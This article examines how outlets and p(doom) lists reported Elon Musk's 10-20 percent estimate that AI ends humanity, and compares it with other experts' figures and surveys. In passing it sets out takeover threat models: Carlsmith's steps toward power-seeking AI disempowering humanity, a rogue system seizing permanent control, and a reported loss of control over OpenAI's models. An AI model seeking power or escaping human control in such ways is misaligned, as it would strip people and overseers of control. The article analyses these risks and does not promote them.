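SpaceX and xAI left Musk's percentage out of their risk documents, but reporters had been treating it as a risk assessment since March 2024, when Business Insider covered his talk at the Abundance Summit. At least eight other outlets drew on that article. Its headline was "Elon Musk says there could be a 20% chance AI destroys humanity", followed by "but we should do it anyway", and its opening gave the odds as 1 in 5. The article also quoted Musk's looser wording, in which he said he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance was "about 10% or 20% or something like that".

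The headline keeps a little of Musk's caution with "could be" but omits the 10 percent at the low end of his estimate. "We should do it anyway" goes further than the quotation, in which he said that the probable positive scenario outweighs the negative one but did not recommend anything. It is still a reasonable guess at his opinion, since he owned a company that was building AI.

Business Insider also wrote that Musk had "recalculated his previous risk assessment", while noting that he had not said how he reached the figure. Nothing in the talk suggests that he had calculated anything. It is also unclear which earlier assessment the reporter meant. At Lancaster House in November 2023, Musk had said "not zero percent" and, an hour later, 20 percent "bad", and Business Insider had reported both. The new figure looked like a sharp rise from "not zero", but the top of its range matched the earlier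 20 percent, and only the outcome had become worse.

### How the remark changed as others repeated it

The News International's *Elon Musk issues fresh AI warning* (2024) attributed Business Insider's odds to Musk, reporting that he "has said that there's a 1-in-5 chance". CoinGape's *Elon Musk Continues AI Ambitions Despite Acknowledging 20% Risk to Humanity* presented them as a risk he had acknowledged. The headline of Upstox's *Can AI end humanity?* (2024) accurately gave the figure as "up to 20%", and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) similarly reported that Musk had put the risk "as high as 20%".

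Editors can reasonably lead with the upper end of Musk's range, because people preparing for a danger usually plan for the worst plausible case. But they need to keep the words "up to", because without them readers would take 20 percent as his estimate rather than its upper limit, even though he mentioned 10 percent first.

Some outlets also changed the outcome that Musk's estimate referred to. The News International wrote of a 1-in-5 chance that AI "would prove to be an existential threat". IBTimes UK's *AI Poses 99% Risk to Humanity, but Elon Musk Doesn't Care* gave 10 to 20 percent as the chance of AI "posing an existential threat", and The Hans India's *Elon Musk Warns of 10-20% Chance of AI Threat to Humanity* used similar wording. A threat is something that might cause harm, so these reports gave the chance that AI might end humanity, whereas Musk gave the chance that it will. Someone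 could be certain that AI is an existential threat and still think people have a 95 percent chance of surviving it.

Two outlets altered Musk's quotation. CoinGape printed "10% to 20%" where Musk had said "10% or 20%", a change Diamandis also made in his own write-up. Upstox replaced "I probably agree with Geoff Hinton that" with an ellipsis, which made the number look like Musk's own estimate. Upstox also wrote in its summary that the benefits "far" outweigh the risks, but Musk had not said "far".

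VCPost's *Elon Musk Claims AI Could Destroy Humanity* reversed who agreed with whom. It reported that Musk said AI could end humanity, and that Hinton "agreed with the billionaire" and supplied the 10 or 20 percent figure. It also attributed Musk's sentence about the positive scenario to Hinton. The writer probably misread Musk's "I probably agree with Geoff Hinton". The mistake matters because it makes a scientist appear to confirm a businessman's estimate, when Musk was deferring to Hinton.

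VCPost then cited a 2023 survey from the Yale CEO Summit, in which 8 percent of chief executives said AI could destroy humanity within five years and 34 percent said it could within ten. These percentages are shares of executives who think the outcome is possible, and all 42 percent could put its probability at one in a thousand. Next to Musk's number, however, the percentages look like more estimates of the same kind.

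Outlets also disagreed about whether Musk had become more or less worried. Benzinga's Spanish edition presented his optimism as a surprising change from his earlier warnings. Upstox saw a "significant contrast" in the opposite direction, because in November he had said only that the chance of AI "going bad" was not zero, without mentioning the end of humanity. But in September 2023 he had told reporters that there was some chance AI "will kill us all". Each outlet made its comparison with one earlier remark, and his 2023 remarks varied enough to support either conclusion.

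Reporters also disagreed about whether 10 to 20 percent was a lot. The Hans India called it a "small probability". When Musk used the range again in Riyadh that October, Quiroz-Gutierrez called it "a pretty good chance the technology backfires". Quartz opened its report on Riyadh by saying Musk thought AI could go bad "by the end of the decade", although its quotation from him includes no date. The deadline seems to come from a question by his interviewer, again Diamandis, about how capable AI would be by then.

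Still, most of the reports quoted Musk accurately. The Hans India, The News International and several others printed his sentence about Hinton in full, with every hedge. The Hans India and IBTimes UK also repeated Business Insider's caveat that Musk gave no method for his estimate. The News International applied the caveat to his claim that the good scenario outweighs the bad, which he also had not explained. Anyone who read past the headlines could have seen that his estimate was a loose remark.

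### Yampolskiy's eight nines

Business Insider asked Roman Yampolskiy, who directs a cybersecurity laboratory at the University of Louisville, for his reaction, and he said Musk was "a bit too conservative". Yampolskiy's own figure was not a response to Musk's, since he had posted "I am at 99.999999%" on X on 12 March, a week before the summit, with a link to an online list of such estimates.

Several outlets then focused on the gap between Musk's and Yampolskiy's estimates. Yampolskiy had been commenting on Musk's figure, but the headline of Windows Central's *AI safety researcher warns there's a 99.999999% probability AI will end humanity* goes on to say that Musk "conservatively" dwindles it down to 20 percent, as though he had started from Yampolskiy's. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* told readers that "Elon Musk disagrees", although Musk had spoken first. The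 TechRadar article was published in April but placed the March summit "earlier this month", which suggests it was closely following Business Insider's text. IBTimes UK's headline stated a rounded version of Yampolskiy's number as fact.

Much of the apparent disagreement between Musk and Yampolskiy could come from estimating risk over different periods. When the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Yampolskiy for his probability in 2024, Yampolskiy asked about the time frame, and Fridman suggested a hundred years, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*. Musk's March figure had no time frame. If his 20 percent covered only the next ten years, and every later decade carried the same risk for as long as people survived, the chance of surviving a century would be 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent, and the chance of doom would be about 89 percent.

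In an interview with Info-Tech Research Group, the host put Yampolskiy's estimate at 99.99 percent and asked whether he was missing a couple of nines. "Keep adding nines," Yampolskiy replied. He said he kept meeting people who expected doom for reasons independent of his, and that each time "another nine has to be added logically".

Each extra nine in Yampolskiy's estimate of doom divides the chance of survival by ten. Adding a nine for each new reason works if every reason would give a 90 percent chance of doom by itself and the reasons are independent. Eight such reasons would leave a survival chance of 0.1 to the eighth power, or one in 100 million, which matches his figure. But arguments for doom tend to share assumptions, such as that somebody will build superintelligence within the century. If there is a 1 percent chance that nobody does, and people survive in that case, the chance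 of doom can't exceed 99 percent, however many reasons he adds.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is close to certain of disaster. Even so, *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the book's website, denies that he is 99.999 percent confident, because "five nines would constitute an insane degree of confidence". Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.999999 percent has eight nines.

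The choice of expert also affected how Musk came across. He looked like a moderate next to Yampolskiy, but would have looked like an alarmist next to Yann LeCun, then at Meta, who put the chance below 0.01 percent. TechRadar was fairer because it included both. Fridman said that engineers building the most advanced systems usually put the chance at between 1 and 20 percent, which places Musk at the high end among his competitors.

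In its scale, TechRadar gave Hinton's estimate as 10 percent within 20 years. It then quoted Musk agreeing with Hinton on "about 10% or 20%" and did not comment on the difference.

### Musk in the p(doom) lists

Lists of p(doom) values kept the remark in circulation longer than the news stories did. Yampolskiy linked to one of them, the *List of p(doom) values* kept by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. It places Musk among scientists and forecasters, between Lina Khan, who headed the US Federal Trade Commission, and an average for machine learning researchers. It also includes ordinary dangers for comparison, such as one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette or a year of weekly BASE jumping. The chance of dying at Russian roulette can be calculated from the number of chambers, and accident records give a rough figure for BASE jumping. The list presents Musk's number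 in the same way, although nothing comparable supports it.

PauseAI warns that people define doom differently and often leave out the time horizon, "which makes comparing a bit difficult". The remaining probability can also mean different things. The group's founder, Joep Meindertsma, says in a note that his own remaining 60 percent "consists largely of 'we can pause'", while Musk described his remaining 80 percent to Cruz as extreme prosperity for all. Both men think a good outcome is more likely than not, but Meindertsma's depends on people stopping the AI development that Musk is pursuing.

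A widely read online table edited by volunteers was worse. In autumn 2026 it gave Musk's p(doom) as "c. 10–30%", with no date, outcome or time horizon. It cited a March 2024 Business Insider report, in which the highest figure from Musk is 20 percent. He has not said 30 percent in any of the statements covered here, so an editor may have misremembered the range or confused it with someone else's. Other rows have notes on what the person meant, and the table lists Hinton's own estimate separately from the one he moderated.

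How much this matters is easier to see with a few numbers that would sit close together on any such list.

| Person and year | Figure | Event | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024 | 10 or 20 percent | AI ends humanity | Not stated | Abundance Summit |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2024 | 10 to 20 percent | Human extinction | Thirty years | BBC radio interview |
| Adam Gleave, 2019 | 10 to 20 percent | AI causes "a significant risk of harm", with the best safety work | Not stated | AI Impacts |
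| Toby Ord, 2020 | 10 percent | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | By 2120 | AI Impacts |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 20 percent | Most humans die | Within ten years of building powerful AI | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10 percent | Human extinction | The next decade | Axios |

Gleave, an AI safety researcher, gave 30 to 40 percent if a middling amount of safety work is done and 60 to 70 percent if none is. Christiano, who formerly led OpenAI's work on alignment, gave 20 percent for mass death and 46 percent for humanity having "irreversibly messed up our future". The volunteers' table has only one space per person, so it lists 50 percent for Christiano and puts the 20 percent in a footnote.

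AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, the research group's draft page from which the Gleave and Ord rows come, has a column for exactly what each person was estimating. Musk isn't on it, but AI Impacts last changed the page in December 2023, before he adopted Hinton's range. It also sets out how two people reached their totals. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, multiplied six probabilities for the period to 2070:

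- it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically (65 percent);
- there are strong incentives to build them (80 percent);
- safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive (40 percent);
- some of the unsafe ones seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage (65 percent);
- this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 percent);
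- that outcome counts as an existential catastrophe (95 percent).

Each step in Carlsmith's estimate assumes the ones before it, and multiplying their probabilities gives about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10 percent. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, used the same model and got 77 percent. A stated method doesn't make people agree, but it lets readers find the steps where Soares and Carlsmith differ, which they can't do with Musk's and Hinton's estimates.

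The forecaster Peter Wildeford listed possible futures up to 2100 and added up the probabilities of the bad ones. His total for AI is about 25 percent, a little above Musk's range, but human extinction caused by AI or its owners accounts for only 1.2 percentage points of it. Most of the rest comes from futures in which a rogue system takes permanent control, people use AI to seize power, or animals or digital minds are mistreated. A reader who saw only "25%" on a list would think Wildeford was more worried about extinction than Musk, though he rated it roughly ten times less likely.

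Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* sorts people by whether they think anyone can control advanced AI. It also marks those who lead or co-founded companies building the most advanced systems, a group that includes Musk. PauseAI's list and the volunteers' table describe him by his jobs at Tesla, SpaceX and X but omit xAI, the company most relevant to his opinion on this subject.

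The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects to quoting such probabilities, saying that people in Silicon Valley trade them "a bit like baseball cards". It prefers full quotations with the year, and argues that a single probability can't show whether a person thinks the world is unable to prevent a catastrophe or merely unwilling.

### Reports that treated the figure as a guess

*AI safety expert predicts a 99.999999% chance of p(doom)*, published by TweakTown, a site that mostly covers computer hardware, called Musk's estimate "something akin to wild guesswork". It described Yampolskiy, too, as trying to raise serious concerns "rather than actually predicting" certain doom. "Guesswork" is accurate, but "wild" is a little unfair because Musk was deferring to Hinton. The description of Yampolskiy is probably wrong, given his explanation of the nines. The article also complained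 that Musk's assessment leaves out the annihilation of humanity, but he had named it in the sentence before the percentage.

Alexei Lukatsky, who called Musk's estimate subjective in RTVI's article, also cited a survey that is evidence against Sergei Karelov's view that most specialists share it. The survey's 2,778 AI researchers gave a median answer of about 5 percent for extinction or a similarly bad outcome, so a majority cannot have answered 10 to 20 percent. Between a third and a half gave 10 percent or more, depending on the wording of the question. A minority of very high answers raised the average to 14.4 percent on one version. Someone who saw only the average could easily conclude that researchers as a group shared Musk's estimate.

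Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, would not give a percentage. "It's not zero," she told Fortune in August 2026, and "Anything beyond that is just me guessing". The headline of Royle (2026), *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, adds that Ibrahim "disagrees with Elon Musk's predictions". But in the article she disagrees with his forecast of an abundance in which money will not matter by 2036. On extinction, she used the same words Musk had used in an Economist interview published two weeks earlier, which was widely misreported as giving a new estimate of 10 to 20 percent. Royle wrote that Musk "has consistently painted a utopian picture", omitting two years of warnings that Fortune itself had reported.

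Ibrahim's caution is more honest than repeating someone else's number, but she still has to judge how large the risk is. In 2023 she signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Nobody would sign that about a one-in-a-billion danger, so she must have a rough estimate in mind, even if she would call it a guess.

Quiroz-Gutierrez instead pointed out, in the headline of an article on the Riyadh remark, that Musk was giving these odds "even while he raises billions for his own startup xAI". The article is about what Musk is doing while believing this, so a rough figure is enough, and it does not try to establish whether 10 to 20 percent is right. The same reasoning is the best justification for most of the coverage. Although Musk's opinion is poor evidence of how dangerous AI is, it does indicate that someone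 building it thinks the danger is serious, and the public has an obvious interest in knowing that.

Axios made this argument in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's post announcing that he was leaving Anthropic had drawn more than 110 million views. It warned against taking the odds at face value, because inside an AI company a 10 percent p(doom) "can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty". It then asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-10 chance of ending in catastrophe. A real safety chief would base such a number on test results and accident records, and Musk has neither. But even if Boeing's safety chief gave that number without data, reporters would be right to print it, and passengers would want to know why the company was still building the plane.

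## What the statements amount to when compared

To interpret Musk's estimates, a listener needs to know how bad an outcome he meant and what period the risk covered. The table lists the dated statements in which he described how large the danger was, in figures or in words.

| Date and occasion | Outcome | Number | Horizon | Who supplied the outcome | Hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | "something seriously dangerous happening" | None | Five years, "Ten years at most" | Musk | None quoted |
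| 2017, Neuralink staff | "success [of making AI safe]" | 5 to 10 percent for success | None | Musk (a newspaper added the bracketed words) | "Maybe" |
| April 2023, Carlson | "civilizational destruction" | "not trivial" | None | Musk | "however small one may regard that probability" |
| May 2023, CNBC | "destroys humanity" | "not zero" | None | Faber | "Hopefully" |
| May 2023, Wall Street Journal | "annihilating humanity" | "small", "not zero" | None | Musk | None quoted |
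| September 2023, US Capitol | "kill us all" | "above zero", "low" | None | A reporter | "some chance", "I think" |
| November 2023, Sunak | "bad" | 20 percent | None | Musk | None quoted |
| March 2024, Abundance Summit | End of humanity | "10% or 20%" | None | Musk | "some chance", "probably", "about", "or something like that" |
| September 2024, All-In | "human annihilation" | 20 percent | None | Musk | None quoted |
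| October 2024, Riyadh | "goes bad" | 10 to 20 percent | None | Musk | "could be" |
| February 2025, Rogan | "annihilation" | 20 percent | None | Musk | "I think" |
| March 2025, Cruz | "killer robots annihilating humanity" | 20 percent, maybe 10 | Five to ten years, or ten | Cruz | "maybe" |
| July 2025, Tesla owners | "situation like Terminator" | 10 percent | None | Musk | "I think", "maybe" |
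| July 2025, Grok 4 launch | AI turns out badly | None, but a good outcome more likely | None | Musk | None quoted |
| July 2026, The Economist | Killer robots wiping out humanity | "not zero" | Ten years | Minton Beddoes, who also supplied the horizon | None quoted |
| September 2026, Chinese television | Negative scenario | 10 percent | None reported | Unclear | Unknown, as only a paraphrase survives |

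Eight rows give a percentage for a bad outcome. Only the Cruz row has a time limit, which Musk gave because Cruz asked. Musk chose the outcome himself in at least six of the eight, and his description still changed from "bad" to the end of humanity, then to "goes bad", annihilation and Terminator. The interviewers' questions therefore explain less of the change in wording than the Cruz and Economist conversations might suggest.

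### Annihilation as one kind of bad outcome

An event can't be more likely than a broader event that includes it. Killer robots annihilating humanity is one way AI could annihilate humanity, which is in turn one way AI could go bad. Musk's figure for killer robots should therefore be no higher than his figure for annihilation, which should be no higher than his figure for AI that "goes bad".

Musk put the chance of annihilation at 20 percent on both All-In and Rogan's podcast, and in Riyadh he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20 percent. Since annihilation is one way for AI to go bad, these answers are consistent only if both probabilities are 20 percent. That leaves no probability for bad outcomes that humanity survives, and neither did his 80/20 split on All-In.

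Musk thinks bad but survivable futures are possible. He described one on Rogan's podcast in February 2025, in remarks that the sports site Sportskeeda quotes in shortened form. He said a "super oppressive woke nanny AI" might execute people for misgendering someone, and called this a "miserable outcome" and "one of the possible outcomes". Most people would survive it. He also said the future is "either going to be super awesome or super bad", so he may use "annihilation" loosely for everything on the super bad side.

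He may also count some unpleasant futures as good. Business Insider's *Elon Musk explains his 80/20 prediction for what AI means for humans* (2024) attached his 20 percent to both annihilation and a "crisis of meaning," in which robots do everything better than people, who no longer know what to do with themselves. The same 20 percent can't cover both, since people would have to survive to lose their sense of purpose. The article adds that Musk joked about annihilation and saw the loss of purpose as the bigger challenge, which makes sense if he considers it the main drawback of the prosperous 80 percent.

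Most of the figures could allow for outcomes between annihilation and prosperity if Musk rounded them. If he rounds to the nearest ten, his 20 percent for annihilation could be as low as 15 and his 80 percent for prosperity as low as 75, which leaves up to 10 points for those outcomes. In his answer to Cruz, he put extreme prosperity at 80 percent, which also leaves 10 points if the bad outcome is at 10 percent, the lower of his two figures.

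One set of beliefs could explain nearly all of Musk's statements from 2024 and 2025: about a 15 percent chance of annihilation, a little over 75 percent for prosperity, and the rest for a small group of miserable but survivable futures. Someone with those beliefs should also have given Cruz a lower number than Rogan, because Cruz asked only about killer robots and a catastrophe could happen without them. For example, one of the five causes of catastrophe that the security consultant Alexei Lukatsky listed for RTVI was a cascade of failures, which requires no machine uprising. Musk's "maybe 10 percent" to Cruz might have been that lower number.

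The split of September 2026 doesn't fit, because annihilation can't be 20 percent if everything negative adds up to the 10 that Life.ru reported.

### The same number over five years and over a century

A risk of P over n years is equivalent to a constant yearly risk r, where

r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

A 20 percent risk of catastrophe over five years leaves an 80 percent chance of avoiding it. The fifth root of 0.8 is about 0.956, so if the risk is the same each year, it is about 4.4 percent a year.

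| Horizon | Yearly risk if the total is 10 percent | Yearly risk if the total is 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.1 percent | 4.4 percent |
| 10 years | 1.0 percent | 2.2 percent |
| 30 years | 0.4 percent | 0.7 percent |
| 100 years | 0.1 percent | 0.2 percent |

Using 20 percent instead of 10 roughly doubles the yearly risk, while spreading either figure over five years instead of a hundred raises it about twentyfold, and Musk usually didn't specify the period. At 1 percent a year, AI would be about as dangerous to everyone as all causes of death combined are to a man of around sixty in a rich country. At 0.1 percent, the risk would be closer to that of a healthy young adult.

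Only his answer to Cruz clearly belongs in a single row of the table, the ten-year row. A Tribune News Service report published on Government Technology also gave his odds as applying "within the next 10 years".

The chance that AI ever ends humanity can't be lower than the chance that it does so by 2035. Musk told Rogan 20 percent with no time limit and, a few weeks later, told Cruz up to 20 percent within ten years. Both 20 percent figures can be right only if almost all the danger falls before 2035. Musk has never said that the danger will pass, but he could defend that view. He expects AI to surpass humanity around 2030, and if the first systems to do so treat people well, they might continue to do so and prevent anyone from building worse ones.

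### From 5 percent safe to 80 percent good

In 2017 Musk gave efforts to make AI safe a 5 to 10 percent chance of success. From 2023 on he gave a good future a chance of 80 percent or more. If "safe" and "good" mean the same thing, his odds of a good outcome rose by a factor of at least 36, from 1 to 9 (10 percent) to 4 to 1 (80 percent). Going from 5 percent to 90 percent would multiply the odds by 171. To justify even the smaller change, he would need evidence 36 times as likely to appear in a world where AI turns out well as in one where it turns out badly.

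Musk has never mentioned any such evidence. He sounded more hopeful on Rogan's podcast in 2025 than he had in 2017, but Deccan Herald quotes him as calling AI "something we should be worried about" on that podcast. People who change their minds that much usually say something surprised them.

Alternatively, he may have been describing different events. If s is the chance of making AI safe and f is the chance of disaster if that effort fails, the chance of disaster is (1 − s) × f. With s at 5 to 10 percent and disaster at 10 to 20 percent, f is between about 11 and 22 percent. Musk could have believed both figures if he thought that AI would still turn out well at least about four times in five when efforts to make it safe failed.

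That sounds odd for 2017 but is close to his position in 2026, when he expected people to lose control and also expected abundance. Even before the Neuralink talk, he had a broad idea of an acceptable outcome. In 2016, according to The Next Web, he said that in the "benign situation" people would be so far below AI in intelligence that "we'd be like a pet, or a house cat". Someone who considers that benign can be sure that humans will fail to control AI and still be fairly relaxed about the result.

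Musk's 10 to 20 percent estimates probably differ from his 2017 estimate partly because they describe different events and partly because his mood was much darker in 2017. We can't calculate how much each contributed, because he never defined "success" and gave no figure for what happens without it.

### Why the number stayed put

Musk's percentage stayed between 10 and 20 from March 2024 to September 2026, while AI changed a great deal. For example, xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, and according to Fortune (2025), xAI's Jimmy Ba said the company had not even had Grok 2 twelve months earlier.

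There is a good case that Hinton's range became for Musk what psychologists call an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates towards it. Musk took the range from Hinton, and at the Tesla owners' event he was plainly recalling it. He also gave 20 percent both for annihilation and for any bad future, which someone working out each answer afresh would be unlikely to do. This is stronger evidence of anchoring than the lack of change in his estimates over time.

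But a constant estimate can also be sensible. A good forecast already accounts for expected progress, so it should change only when something surprising happens. In March 2024 Musk gave even odds that AI would surpass every individual human by the end of 2025, so progress that shocked other people may have seemed slow to him. The new evidence was also mixed. OpenAI's loss of control over its models was a reason to worry more, but growing support for a slowdown among AI companies was a reason to worry less.

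The passage of time should have made little difference either. Suppose Musk meant 20 percent by March 2035, with the risk spread evenly. After eighteen months without a catastrophe, the chance for the remaining eight and a half years is 1 − 0.8^0.85, or about 17 percent, which is still 20 percent in round numbers.

This defence explains why the number didn't have to change much, but not why Musk used the same number for several events. The anchor explains both. Still, if the borrowed figure was reasonable to begin with, it remains reasonable even after years of repetition, as long as nothing important changes.

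### Musk's record on dates

The defence of a steady number relies on Musk's timetable, so it matters how well he forecasts. In April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) reports that he expected it to be smarter than all humans within five years. Musk had previously expected full artificial general intelligence in 2029, so he had brought the date forward by about four years.

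In January 2026, after the forecast's deadline at the end of 2025, Musk said that AI could do "probably half or more" of the jobs that don't involve "shaping atoms", in an interview reported by Fortune (2026). In July he said that it wrote software better than at least 90 percent of professional engineers and, according to RTVI, would soon reach 99 percent. A system smarter than any one human would already outperform all of them. By his own account, then, the forecast failed, though AI had come a long way towards it in at least one field. The failure doesn't count heavily against him, because he had given the forecast even odds, and half of all such forecasts should fail.

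He was much vaguer with Cruz. A few weeks after telling Rogan that AI would be smarter than any individual within a year or two, he said that "in 10 years" it would be smarter than the smartest human. The two answers are compatible, since AI that reached that level by 2027 would still be there in 2035, but a listener who heard only the second would have thought him cautious.

His date for AI that surpasses all humans combined has been steadier. He gave 2029 or 2030 in March 2024, about 2028 or 2029 that October, 2029 or 2030 on Rogan's podcast, 2030 in January 2026, and "around five years" in July 2026, or about 2031. This prediction may be impossible to check. Lukatsky told RTVI that the sum of human intelligence can't be measured, and suggested a more careful claim, which observers could test, that by the early 2030s AI could surpass almost any individual across a very wide range of intellectual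 tasks.

Musk's predicted dates for robots changed faster. In September 2024 he told All-In that robots would "vastly exceed" people in number in 30 years. Seven weeks later, in Riyadh, he said they would outnumber people by 2040. "Vastly exceed" is a larger claim than "outnumber", which may explain some of the difference.

Morris notes that Musk's forecasts are often premature, especially about products he is trying to sell. Besides his forecasts about self-driving Teslas, Musk promised that SpaceX would fly to Mars by 2024, and the Cybertruck came out more than two years late. Even so, he told The Economist in 2026, "People don't realise that what I'm saying will come to pass".

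These mistakes are about timing, and in nearly all of them he predicted events too early. If superintelligence also comes late, the risk he gave Cruz for the ten years to 2035 is too high, but a figure without a time limit could still be correct. His record doesn't show whether he judges the size of a danger well, because he has given very few percentages for events whose outcomes are now known.

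### How researchers and forecasters ask the question

In the Grok 4 demonstration, xAI's model gave the Los Angeles Dodgers a 21.6 percent chance of winning baseball's next World Series, making them the favourites, according to Fortune (2025). That is close to Musk's number for annihilation, but people could check the baseball forecast because everyone agrees on what winning the World Series means and the season ended that autumn. The Dodgers won, though one win doesn't show that 21.6 percent was too low.

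Surveys about extinction can define the event, even though their estimates can't be compared with outcomes. In late 2023 AI Impacts ran the survey of 2,778 researchers that Lukatsky cited, and it varied the wording between groups. The 5 percent median came from a question about future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and the median was 10 percent. A third repeated the first question with a limit of 100 years, and the median was again 5 percent.

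The researchers therefore did no better than Musk on one of the tests above. Extinction through loss of control is one kind of extinction caused by AI, yet it received a higher median estimate than AI-caused extinction overall. Different people answered each version of the question, so individuals may not have contradicted themselves, but the wording plainly affected the answers more than the logic did. Adding a 100-year limit did not change the median, perhaps because people who think about the far future tend to look about a century ahead.

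Musk's answer to the survey would be hard to predict even from all his statements. In July 2026 he said that people were unlikely to be in control in ten years. If that counts as permanent and severe disempowerment, his answer should be above 50 percent. If it doesn't, because the AI would look after everyone, his answer might be 10 or 20 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute used stricter definitions in its 2022 forecasting tournament. It defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. AI experts gave a median of 3 percent for extinction caused by AI by 2100 and 12 percent for a catastrophe. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier questions, gave about 0.4 and 2 percent. Both groups rated a catastrophe several times more likely than extinction, while Musk gives about the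 same number for either.

The two groups of participants argued with each other for months and ended almost as far apart as they began. So Musk's steadiness is not unusual, even among people trying hard to update their views. Both exercises also came before the models of 2025 and 2026, and respondents might answer differently now.

How far Musk's estimate exceeds the researchers' depends on the period each covers. Spread evenly, the researchers' 5 percent over 100 years is about 0.05 percent a year. Musk's 10 to 20 percent over the ten years in the Cruz interview is 1 to 2 percent a year, which is 20 to 40 times higher. The gap is smaller if the researchers expect most of the danger in the next few decades. If Musk meant a century everywhere except in the Cruz interview, his estimate elsewhere is two to four times theirs.

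### What a rough number can still tell people

Philosophers who treat probability as a degree of belief usually explain it through bets. Someone who puts an event at 20 percent should think that a ticket paying $100 if it happens is worth $20. This doesn't work for human extinction, because nobody could collect. Minton Beddoes avoided this problem by asking Musk whether he would board a rocket with the same odds, since willingness to take a risk reveals something about a person's beliefs without any payout. His reply was too unclear to use as evidence of what he believed.

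Listeners can still learn from his figures roughly how large he thinks the danger is. If he rounds to the nearest ten, his "10 or 20" covers anything from about 5 to 25 percent. That range is far from both Yann LeCun's 0.01 percent and Roman Yampolskiy's near-certainty, and it implies that Musk thinks a good outcome is much more likely than a bad one. Whether he says 10 or 20 on a particular day adds very little information.

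Musk's estimates are precise enough for some decisions. If a two-week delay for safety tests is worthwhile when the risk is 5 percent, it is even more worthwhile at 25 percent, so a government considering such a rule doesn't need a better estimate from him. But the choice of whether to build superintelligence at all can depend on which of his numbers is used. At a 10 percent risk, building it breaks even if the loss from catastrophe would be 9 times the gain from success. At 20 percent, it breaks even if the loss would be 4 times the gain. Someone who thinks the loss would be about 6 times the gain should therefore build at Musk's lower number and refuse at his higher one.
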